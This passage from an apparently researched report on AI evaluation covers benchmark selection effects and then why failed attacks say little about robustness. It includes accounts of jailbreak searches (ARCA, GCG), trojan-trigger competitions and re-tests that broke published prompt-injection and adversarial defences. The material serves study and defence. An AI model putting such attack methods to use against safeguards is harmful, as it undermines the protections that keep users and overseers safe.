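The same issues arise when evaluators select whole tasks. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of the tasks in BIG-bench. BIG-Bench Hard dropped those tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the other exclusions: tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, and tasks that graders couldn't score as multiple-choice or by exact match. Because of this selection, people were ahead of models on all 23 remaining tasks, so the number of tasks on which models beat people started at zero and could only go up.

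The models had answered directly. Chain-of-thought prompting shows a model a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, so that it writes out its steps before answering. Schaeffer and colleagues tested both methods on all 23 tasks with Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code. Chain-of-thought prompting did better on average, mostly because of large gains on algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. On more ordinary language tasks, the gains were modest and some scores fell.

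Regression to the mean explains little of this gain, because Schaeffer and colleagues did new runs of both methods with the same model. Their direct-answer results also closely matched the earlier published ones on every task but one. Selection matters more for how far the gain generalises. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that the method helps most when a task is difficult, needs several steps, and has shown little improvement as models got larger. Choosing tasks on which direct answers fell short of human performance favours such tasks.

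Suppose that chain-of-thought prompting raises scores by 20 points on the 35% of tasks where models were behind people, and lowers them by two points on the other 65%. Testing only the first group would show a gain of 20 points, while the average gain across all tasks would be 5.7 points. These numbers are hypothetical, and measuring the real difference would require running the tasks that BIG-Bench Hard left out, both with and without chain-of-thought prompting.

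The choice of model also favoured the new method. Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, and picked Codex because it had done best on these tasks in earlier results. Codex had also gained more from chain-of-thought prompting than the other two models in those results, so its gain is probably larger than a typical model's.

The gain is not clear evidence of better reasoning either. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the worked examples so that the steps were nonsense but the final answers were still right. Codex did almost as well with these as with valid reasoning, and better than when it answered directly. At least three of the original sets of examples already contained logical errors that nobody had noticed.

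The way evaluators average tasks can also lower the starting score, as it does in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the replacement for BIG-Bench Hard. Kazemi and colleagues give the top general-purpose model a score of 9.8% and the top reasoning model 44.8%, but these are harmonic means, which give most weight to the lowest scores. For two tasks with scores of 90% and 5%, the ordinary mean is 47.5% and the harmonic mean is 9.5%. By ordinary accuracy, the best scores in the two categories were 23.9% and 54.2%. A later model that improves only on its worst tasks could therefore raise the headline figure sharply while its ordinary accuracy hardly changes.

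### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning entry put the word "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, asking, for example, what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models scored near chance, but many larger ones scored below it, apparently because they chose the answer that would have been correct without the "not".

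Entrants to the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) had to show that larger models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored worse on their task. The organisers then tested the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to guard against tasks that depended on the quirks of one family. They gave third prizes to 11 of the 99 entries and awarded no higher prizes. They also had people check a sample of the answers, because a simple true-or-false quiz with its answers switched would show the same decline. Agreement was at least 98% on every winning task.

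*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM, a family of Google models, on the winning tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance kept falling as the models got larger on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on the last it rose throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn to do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering the question without the "not", and that the largest models learn to ignore the easier task.

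Chance in the original results can't explain much of the recovery. Each task had at least 300 examples, so the margin of error on an accuracy was a few points. Wei and colleagues also ran all four sizes of PaLM themselves, and performance within that family fell and then recovered on tasks that other people had chosen using other models. The task on which PaLM improved throughout is a better candidate for a selection effect. It used simple algebra problems with misleading examples, and McKenzie and colleagues report a decline on GPT-3 and some other families, but not on all. Requiring entrants to show a decline on GPT-3 would favour tasks like this one, where GPT-3 declines but some other families don't.

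The contest also favoured tasks on which performance fell and did not recover within the range of models available at the time. The winners are therefore mostly tasks on which performance never recovers, or recovers only in models larger than those the organisers had. Some later recoveries were to be expected, and they do not show how often larger models overcome a weakness. The number of winners also does not show how common such weaknesses are, because entrants were searching for them.

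Recovery did not mean the models had solved the tasks. On several, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, and on the negated questions even the best model was near chance. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues question whether three of the recoveries should count as recoveries. They also report results for GPT-4 on five tasks. It did better on three, had mixed results on one, and did poorly on one that asks a model to end a famous quotation in an unfamiliar way.

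Scores also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example, the steady decline with model size disappeared on all four remaining tasks. When the example included written-out reasoning, PaLM models of every size solved nearly all the problems on one logic task where the largest had previously done no better than the smallest. The original declines are sound evidence about those models with those prompts, but much weaker evidence that making models larger makes them worse at the underlying skill.

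### Splitting a score by difficulty

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues offer a way to separate a change in the model from a change in the test. It rests on the weighted sum introduced earlier:

accuracy = Σ p(h) · A(h)

Here p(h) is the share of items at difficulty level h, and A(h) is the model's accuracy on them. A model with 95% accuracy on easy items and 45% on hard ones scores

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%

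on a test that is 80% easy and 20% hard, but

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 45% = 60%

on one that is 30% easy and 70% hard. The model hasn't changed. Now suppose a newer model raises accuracy on hard items to 75% and does no better on easy ones. Its score goes from 85% to 91% on the first test and from 60% to 81% on the second, so the same improvement looks more than three times as large on the harder test.

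To recover the original score from the harder test, we need to know the original mix of difficulties and the accuracy at each difficulty level. The harder test's items at each level must also be representative of the original items at that level. They remain representative if the test was made harder by adding a random sample of hard items or by removing easy items at random.

When a test keeps only the items one model fails, reweighting its easy and hard items does not recover accuracy on the original test. Suppose the original test is 80% easy items and 20% hard ones, and the model used for filtering, the adversary, scores 95% on the easy items and 45% on the hard ones, or 85% overall. The easy items it fails may be unusual, perhaps because they contain a negation. On the filtered test it scores 0% on both groups, so its score is 0% under any weights. A related model that scores 40% on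 the remaining easy items and 20% on the hard ones would get 36% after reweighting, even if its accuracy on the original test was also close to 85%. Reweighting fails because the remaining easy items are harder than typical easy items, at least for models that share the adversary's weakness.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three collections of small pictures, showing everyday objects (CIFAR-10), clothing and handwritten digits. They measured a picture's difficulty by how often a range of earlier classifiers got it wrong, and sorted the pictures into five levels. They then built harder versions of each collection. In one, half the pictures were a random sample and half were the hardest available. In another, they also removed the easiest pictures from the random half. They trained two kinds of network on each version, a convolutional one (a design suited to images) and a simpler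 one, and tested each on both the harder version and the original mix. For CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Network | Training pictures | Score on the harder version | Score on the original mix | Original score recovered by reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Original mix | – | 77.1% | – |
| Convolutional | Half hardest | 69.1% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| Convolutional | Half hardest, easiest removed | 67.9% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
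| Simple | Original mix | – | 43.2% | – |
| Simple | Half hardest | 26.6% | 33.8% | 33.6% |
| Simple | Half hardest, easiest removed | 24.6% | 24.5% | 24.9% |

For these two versions, reweighting recovered a score within one point of the measured one across all three collections and both networks. It worked less well for a third version, in which the hardest pictures included equal numbers of each kind of object, because that changes which pictures represent each level of difficulty. For the simple network on clothing, the recovered score was 78.8% when the true one was 75.0%. This distortion was mild compared with that from keeping only one model's failures.

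The table also shows that a raw drop in score can combine the effect of a harder test with a real loss of accuracy. The retrained convolutional network scored eight points lower on the half-hardest version than the original network had on the original mix. Nearly all of that drop came from the harder test, since the retrained network lost only 0.4 points on the original mix. The simple network's score fell by 16.6 points, of which 9.4 were a real loss of accuracy on the original mix. When the easiest pictures were removed from training, it lost 18.7 points on the original mix.

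These losses came mostly from easier pictures. The networks trained on harder versions generally did better than the original network on the hardest one or two levels and worse on the other three or four. The drop on the easiest level was especially large when the training set left those pictures out. Developers who train on failure-selected data and report only a failure-selected score could therefore make a model worse overall while its score improves. These results don't show whether large language models would lose as much, since the networks were small and trained from scratch, and the convolutional one lost very little.

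Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing accuracy at each level of difficulty instead of one average. If a single number is necessary, they suggest weighting every level equally, so that adding hard items doesn't by itself lower the score.

### Scales that allow for difficulty

Other methods build difficulty into the score. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrow a formula from educational testing:

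chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones (earlier, a was the adversary's accuracy). With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance with one of difficulty 3. Its accuracy depends heavily on which questions it gets, but a set of either kind should give roughly the same estimate of its ability. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from the results of 102 language models, then gave each new model the questions most informative about its ability, so stronger models got harder questions.

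One study compared an adaptive method with MAGI, a fixed set of questions that its developer had chosen to be difficult. The study used the same number of questions from each to predict how a model would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. MAGI's predictions were off by 14.5 places on average, and the adaptive method's by 8.3. The models were at various stages of training, and many were much weaker than those for which people usually build difficult tests, so the adaptive method's advantage may be smaller for the strongest models.

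The formula also helps with wrong answer keys, because it gives less weight to questions that separate strong models from weak ones poorly, and these are often mislabelled. But it assumes that a single number describes a model's ability at the task, so it can correct for a test with too many hard questions but not for questions aimed at one model's weaknesses. If a test contains only questions that one adversary model failed, that model will get a very low ability estimate however accurately the evaluators know each question's difficulty.

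Kwa and colleagues use a similar formula but measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, which doesn't depend on models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from about a second to 30 hours. They added a set of very short ones so that models from before 2023 could complete some. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and o3, a leading model in 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

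Time horizons put weak and strong models on the same scale, which a test where scores start at zero cannot do. But they have their own selection problems. The time for a task comes only from people who finished it, and on the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If slower people were more likely to give up, the recorded times are too short. The choice of people matters even more, because on a small set of real software problems, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A model's time horizon could therefore differ by a large factor depending on whom it is compared with. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate of growth than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift the estimates for all the models in the same direction.

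## When an attack fails: telling a robust target from a weak attack

When an attack fails on a defence, evaluators have no equivalent of the answer key they use to check a model's answers, because nobody knows in advance whether a successful attack exists. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) gives the two possible explanations for the failure. The target may be robust, or the attack may be too weak to show that it isn't. The result looks the same in both cases, so how much it reveals about the target depends on how often the attack would succeed against a weak target.

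### How many of the survivors are robust

Suppose there are 100 defences, of which 10 are robust and survive every attack. An evaluator's attacks break 80% of the other 90. Eighteen weak defences then survive along with the 10 robust ones, so only 36% of the survivors are robust. In general, if a share π of the defences is robust and the attacks break a share d of the weak ones, the robust share of the survivors is

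π ÷ [π + (1 − π)(1 − d)]

The share d is the attacks' detection rate. The answer also depends heavily on how many defences were robust to begin with:

| Detection rate (d) | Robust share of survivors, if 10 in 100 are robust | Robust share of survivors, if 1 in 100 is robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% | 36% | 5% |
| 98% | 85% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

(Filtering concentrates questions with wrong answer keys by the same arithmetic.)

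A second attack helps only if it breaks defences that the first did not. If it breaks 80% of the 18 weak survivors, the robust share of survivors rises from 36% to 74%. If it is a close variant of the first attack and fails on the same 18, the share stays at 36%. In their 2019 guidelines for testing defences, Carlini and colleagues give the example of two popular attacks on image classifiers that are nearly identical apart from a random first step, so running both adds little.

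Real targets don't divide neatly into robust and weak, and an attack will sometimes succeed against a target that is safe enough to use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, allows for this. If an attack succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against an acceptable one, each independent failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

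Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unacceptable models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A single failure then divides the odds that the target is unacceptable by nine. If the attack instead succeeds 85% of the time against acceptable models, five independent failures divide those odds by only about 7.6. A failure can therefore be weak evidence even when the attack has a high success rate, because the attack may succeed nearly as often against acceptable models.

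The formula requires independent trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the model's last reply, has run one trial, and Kaur thinks counting it as a hundred is the most likely way to misuse the method. Fixed prompts are closer to independent, although many are variations on a few templates. Suppose a model gives no harmful reply to any of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set. This result is good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. It divides the odds that the model's harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 1.3.

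The evidence an evaluator needs also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur's rule is to deploy only if the odds that the target is unsafe are below 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If L is 100 and 10% of defences are robust, a defence that survives the attacks meets this rule only if those attacks break at least about 99.9% of weak defences.

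### The publication filter

Most published defences have already survived some set of attacks. In the example, teams would publish the 28 survivors and drop the 72 defences that broke. The attacks would then have failed in every published evaluation, so readers could not estimate the detection rate. A company that reran the same attacks on a published defence would see them fail again and learn almost nothing.

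The filter also favours weak attacks. Suppose half the teams use attacks that break 98% of weak defences, and the other half use attacks that break 50%. Each half tests five robust defences and 45 weak ones, and publishes only when the defence survives. The teams with strong attacks publish about six papers, and the teams with weak attacks publish about 27. More than 80% of the published evaluations therefore use the weak attacks, though only half the teams used them. A bug in the attack code has the same effect, because it makes the defence look better and the paper easier to publish. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in applying them.

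Teams may also revise a broken defence and test it again. If each version of a weak defence has an independent 20% chance of surviving, about 67% of the teams with weak defences, or 60 of the 90, will have a version that survives within five tries. Only 14% of the published defences would then be robust.

Re-testing can correct this, but in 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Re-tests in 2018, 2020 and 2025 broke most of the defences they examined. Even after a re-test, later papers can still compare against the original figure. Under the guidelines, researchers should therefore cite the lowest accuracy anyone has found. If a defence was reported to have 99% accuracy under attack and a later attack cut this to 80%, they should compare against 80%.

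### Testing attacks on cases with a known solution

To estimate a detection rate, evaluators need targets that they know the attack could break. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to make such targets out of the defence itself. They worked with image classifiers, where the attacker may change each pixel by no more than a set amount. For each test image:

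1. They kept the defended network but removed its last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a label.
2. They made many slightly altered copies of the image. Most were well within the permitted amount of change, and at least one was right at the limit.
3. They trained a new last layer to give one label to the original and the copies well within the limit, and a different label to the copies at the limit. The copies at the limit were now successful attacks by construction.
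4. They ran the attack from the defence's own paper on this modified network and recorded whether it found any successful change, including one they hadn't planted.

An attack that found a solution for fewer than 95% of the images failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences.

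The remaining two defences had not been broken before. In the test of one, the original attack found a solution for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. Correcting this and running the attack for 75 steps instead of 20 raised the share to 100%. The same attack then cut the accuracy of the actual defence from 60% to 1% or less. The other defence included a detector for altered images, which the original attack had not targeted. An attack on both the classifier and the detector cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

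Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack but directed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test couldn't detect this flaw because its modified classifier always labels images correctly before the attack. The other evaluation passed because the test was too easy, with even random changes succeeding on more than 75% of the images.

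All 13 original evaluations had overstated the robustness of the defence. The test caught 11 of them, which shows how often it detects a bad evaluation but not how often it would reject a good one. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test. They did break the defences, but a stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

### How strong were attacks on language models?

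In 2023, Carlini and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They had first tried two of the best automatic attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models. Both search for a string of tokens (words or parts of words) that makes a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. ARCA succeeded in 6% to 8% of cases on Vicuna, a model trained to avoid such output, and GBDA succeeded in at most 1%, so the safety training looked effective.

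Carlini and colleagues built their test cases on the small model GPT-2. They took short passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each one, and recorded how the model continued the passage. Some passages nearly always led to the same continuation but occasionally led to another. The rare continuation became the target, and the attack had to find any sequence that produced it. The targets were harmless, and a random sequence had about a one in a million chance of producing them. They varied the number of tokens the attacker controlled from two to 20, and gave the attacks up to ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed.

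| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

If ARCA had the same 11.1% detection rate against the 90 weak defences in the earlier example, 80 of them would survive, and the robust share would rise only from 10% to 11%. ARCA's failures on Vicuna were therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

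But the planted cases may have been harder than the real task. When the goal was toxic output, ARCA succeeded against GPT-2 in 67% of cases with its tokens before the user's question and 84% with them after. A fairer comparison for Vicuna is LLaMA, the model it was built on, which had no safety training. With tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded in only 2% of cases on LLaMA, so its 6% on Vicuna shows nothing about the safety training. With tokens after the question, the rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, which is some evidence that the training made this attack less effective but doesn't show that a better attack would fail.

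Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, including some built on Vicuna, by altering the image instead of the text. This produced the chosen toxic output every time. They conjectured that better text attacks would eventually do the same to text-only models.

A competition later that year showed how quickly text attacks could improve. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that the organisers had trained to produce 100 texts in response to 1,000 hidden triggers, ten for each text. Participants knew all the texts but only a fifth of the triggers. Standard attacks scored between 0.03 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's output matched the target text. Standard GCG, which repeatedly swaps single tokens, scored 0.07, while the winning team's version scored 0.99. An attack's name is therefore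 a poor guide to its strength, since a report that "GCG failed" could refer to either version.

The winning team hardly ever found the planted triggers, and its inputs resembled them no more closely than randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would have. Its near-perfect score counts any input that makes the model produce the target text. The score is therefore useful for judging whether a model can be made to produce a text, but almost useless for discovering which trigger an attacker planted.

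Recovering one exact input is a harder task, and Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, measured how well a search can do it. Their method, SODA, has full access to the model and sees the probabilities it assigned to each possible output token. On a model with 33 million parameters, it recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens, four times as many as the next-best method. Success depended heavily on length:

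| Model | 1 token | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (33 million parameters) | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 100% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

If SODA fails to find a ten-token input for Qwen, that isn't evidence that no such input exists, because SODA also failed when one certainly existed. A single average over all input lengths would hide this.

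These models are small and old by current standards. On newer ones, a stronger attack's successes can serve as the known solutions. In Damianakis and Psounis's prompt injection study, dividing the fixed text's success rate by the strongest attack's gives the fixed text a detection rate of at most 12% on the breakable scenarios for Qwen3.6-35B and at most 67% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The true rates could be lower, because every attack in the study may have failed on some breakable scenarios.

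A developer could directly measure how often its attacks succeed by running them on a model it knows has the dangerous ability or behaviour. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish their attacks' success rates on them. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how strongly a failed attack on the released model suggests that it lacks the ability or behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results depend on who does the testing, how many rounds of attack they run and what tools the model can use.

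### Diagnostic checks on a failed attack

Some faults in an attack show up without planted solutions, because they make the attack behave in ways a working one would not. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guidelines include several checks for such faults in attacks on image classifiers.

One way to test an attack is to let it change the image more. Its success rate should never fall as the limit is raised, because every change it could make before is still available. If the rate does fall, the search is faulty. But steady improvement doesn't show that the attack is strong. ARCA's success rate on the planted text cases rose from 11.1% to 30.6% with ten times as many tokens, but it still missed more than two-thirds of them.

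An attack that can change an image without limit should succeed every time, since it can turn the image into a picture of something else. If it still fails, the attack is stuck or broken. This check can miss a weak attack that succeeds with large changes but is poor at finding the small ones the defence is supposed to resist.

Evaluators can also compare attacks. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attack that can see inside the model at least as well as one that can't. If the attack with more information does worse, the defence has probably disrupted the gradient, which the attacker uses to work out which small changes to the image will help. If random search succeeds where the main attack failed, the main attack missed a solution. None of these comparisons will reveal a problem if every attack fails for the same reason.

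Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks of this kind into six automatic indicators:

| Indicator | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or produces an error | A gradient that exists but points the wrong way |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image make the attack's score jump, so the gradient is mostly noise | A smooth but misleading gradient |
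| Silent success | The attack found a solution but returned a later, failed attempt | Solutions that the attack never reached |
| Incomplete optimisation | The attack was still improving when it stopped | An attack that has settled in a dead end |
| Transfer failure | The attack fooled a substitute model but not the real target | An attack that failed on both |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | An attack that fails only under the real limit |

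Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven published defences, most of which they chose because earlier work had shown the evaluations to be wrong. At least one indicator flagged a problem in each original evaluation. Once they had fixed the evaluations, the defences' accuracy under attack, originally between 32% and 95%, fell to 9% or less. For one defence, the original attack had found a successful adversarial example for 23% of the images and then discarded it, because of a fault that was present in all four of the most popular attack libraries. The indicators flagged no problems in two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound, one of an undefended model and one of a model with adversarial training.

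The results also show why evaluators can't rely on one standard attack. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of an attack that differed only in the score they optimised. Against one defence, the first version left accuracy at 99% and the second cut it to zero. Against another, the first cut accuracy to 3% and the second left it at 68%. The 2019 guidelines recommend counting an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it, so evaluators don't have to decide which attack is stronger overall.

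Pintor and colleagues then checked six newer defences with a better reputation. Against each one, the attack with no limit failed on at least two of ten images, so they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That criticism is fair, because an attack that gets stuck without a limit could also get stuck with one. But they didn't report a repaired attack that lowered the accuracy of any of the six, so the defences could still be about as robust as the original figures suggested.

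### When planted cases differ from real ones

A detection rate measured on planted cases applies to real weak defences only if the planted cases are about as hard to break. Suppose an attack solves 95% of the planted cases but breaks only 60% of real weak defences. If 10 of 100 defences are robust, an evaluator using the 95% rate would conclude that 69% of the defences that survived the attack were robust, when the true share was 22%. Planted cases that are too hard cause the opposite error, making a good attack look weak.

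Zimmermann and colleagues could make the test harder by training the new last layer on more copies well within the limit, or easier by planting more solutions. They recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack passes, then checking that random changes succeed much less often. A score near 100% therefore partly reflects when the evaluator stopped relaxing the test, and most of the evidence comes from how much more often the attack succeeds than random search.

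Planting a solution can also change the target. In the 2023 competition, one team found that searching for an input that makes the model produce a given text was much faster when the search started from a known trigger for an unrelated text. Training the model on the triggers had apparently created a shortcut between them, which an ordinary model might not have.

Software testers have the same difficulty with bugs they insert into programs on purpose. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) points out that inserted bugs may not look like those programmers make by accident, and that developers can tune a bug-finding tool to the inserted kind. Testers therefore usually report results on real programs as well. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on detecting hidden triggers in AI models, describes detectors that similarly overfitted to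 their training examples, or even to the peculiarities of one round of testing. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping some planted cases secret and adding real defences that other people have already broken.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a target is robust, because the checks cover known faults and a new defence can make an attack fail in a new way. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

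A mathematical proof can rule out the weak-attack explanation, because it covers every change to an image within a stated limit, including changes that no attack has tried. In 2019 such proofs usually required a network designed to make them possible, and they guaranteed resistance only to small changes. They also applied only to the images the researchers had checked, so a defence proven on those images could still fail on others.

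## What stronger attacks found in defences that had passed earlier tests

Four re-tests of published defences, from 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2025, covered 35 defences in total. Most had done well in their own papers' tests, but stronger attacks got better results against 33 of them. This is strong evidence about those 33 but weaker evidence about defences in general, because the researchers chose which ones to attack, and one team left out defences on which its attack was bound to fail.

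### How a defence can hide the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, a list of how much the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Such an attack nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. If a defence makes the gradient misleading or useless, the attack fails, even though small changes to the image would still fool the classifier.

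Suppose a classifier reads a single number between 0 and 1 and switches to the wrong answer once the number passes 0.45. The true input is 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.05. Without a defence, the classifier's confidence in the right answer falls steadily as the number rises, so an attack that follows the gradient raises the number and soon reaches 0.46. Now suppose a defence rounds every input to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to 0.42 still gives 0.4, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move. But 0.46 rounds to 0.5, so the input that fooled the original classifier also fools the defended one.

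*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can keep an attack from getting a usable gradient. Rounding and similar steps leave no gradient, or a wrong one. A defence that alters the image at random produces a different gradient each time, so a single reading misleads the attack. A very long calculation can make the gradient extremely small or large. The paper gives a way to estimate a usable gradient in each case.

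### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and re-tested the nine that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model without offering a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences hid the gradient. The new attacks completely broke six of those seven, leaving accuracy at 9% or less, and partly broke the other. For three of the six, accuracy was measured without the adversarial training that their papers proposed adding. Every attack stayed within the limits that the defence's own paper had set.

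The table compares accuracy under attack for five of the defences.

| Defence | As reported | In the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel's brightness into a row of on-off values. Under the stronger attack, a model with this encoding did worse than one that used adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy. The encoded model had trained only against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. The researchers who proposed random resizing had considered a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The re-test ran such an attack, and it succeeded on every image.

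Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, redraws an image with a generator before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues showed that a perfect version would have 0% accuracy under attack. The real version redraws images imperfectly, which hindered the attack and left accuracy at 55%.

The two defences whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not weaken both use adversarial training. The standard version kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects. Cascade adversarial training kept only 15%, against changes about half as large, but its authors had tested it with a strong attack and had claimed only slightly higher accuracy.

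### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

After 2018, the obvious remedy was for researchers to design attacks against their own defences. The share of defence papers that did so rose from about a third in 2018 to nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences to check whether this had worked. Its attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13, in most cases to that of a baseline model.

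The stronger attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had given the attack an objective that an image could maximise while still being classified correctly. Several defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had been.

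Tramèr and colleagues selected defences from papers that had been accepted at a conference and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. They report results for every defence they initially selected, and state that "we did not cherry-pick the defense evaluations to present based on the results". A team that attacked 26 defences, broke 13 and reported only those would also have a perfect record. Their statement rules out this kind of selective reporting, but the 13 defences they evaluated are still not a random sample.

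Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all 13 defences before publishing. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some version of the underlying ideas may improve robustness, but the original tests hadn't shown it.

### Four versions of Sabre

Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras, filters noise out of an image before classifying it. The paper, which a leading security conference accepted for 2024, reported that the best attack on Sabre succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence.

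Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that some of the results reported for the Sabre defence were impossible. Sabre reportedly kept about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range of brightness. A change that large can turn any image into the same plain grey square, so no classifier could do better than guessing. On a set of speech recordings, the reported accuracy was 84% without an attack and up to 96% with one.

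The cause was a single line in the evaluation code, which replaced Sabre's usable gradient with a poor estimate. Once Carlini corrected the line, accuracy under attack fell to 0% on both CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Diallo and Patras then revised the code three times, and Carlini re-tested each version.

| Version | Main change | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0% accuracy |
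| First revision | Added rounding | Attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 21% of digits |
| Second revision | Different rounding and a new model | Accuracy fell from 90% to 0% |
| Third revision | Removed the rounding | Accuracy fell from 100% to 4% |

Earlier work had found that the same kind of rounding, with no other defence, held attacks to 13%, so the 21% on digits may not mean that the defence partly worked. For the CIFAR-10 result on the first revision, Carlini trained a model with the published code because Diallo and Patras had not yet released their own model.

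Their reply, which Carlini prints in full, shows that the two sides disagreed widely about what a test is for. By "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image, and they considered attacks designed against Sabre outside the paper's scope. They accepted the theory about the grey squares but answered that it did not guarantee that any attack method would find such images. With that answer they were defending a claim about the attacks they had run. If the paper had claimed only that, a better attack would not have contradicted it. Carlini replies that hundreds of defences already resist a fixed list of attacks.

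### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose defences that use a wide range of techniques, and for each one picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Group | Defences | Attack success in the re-test |
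|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
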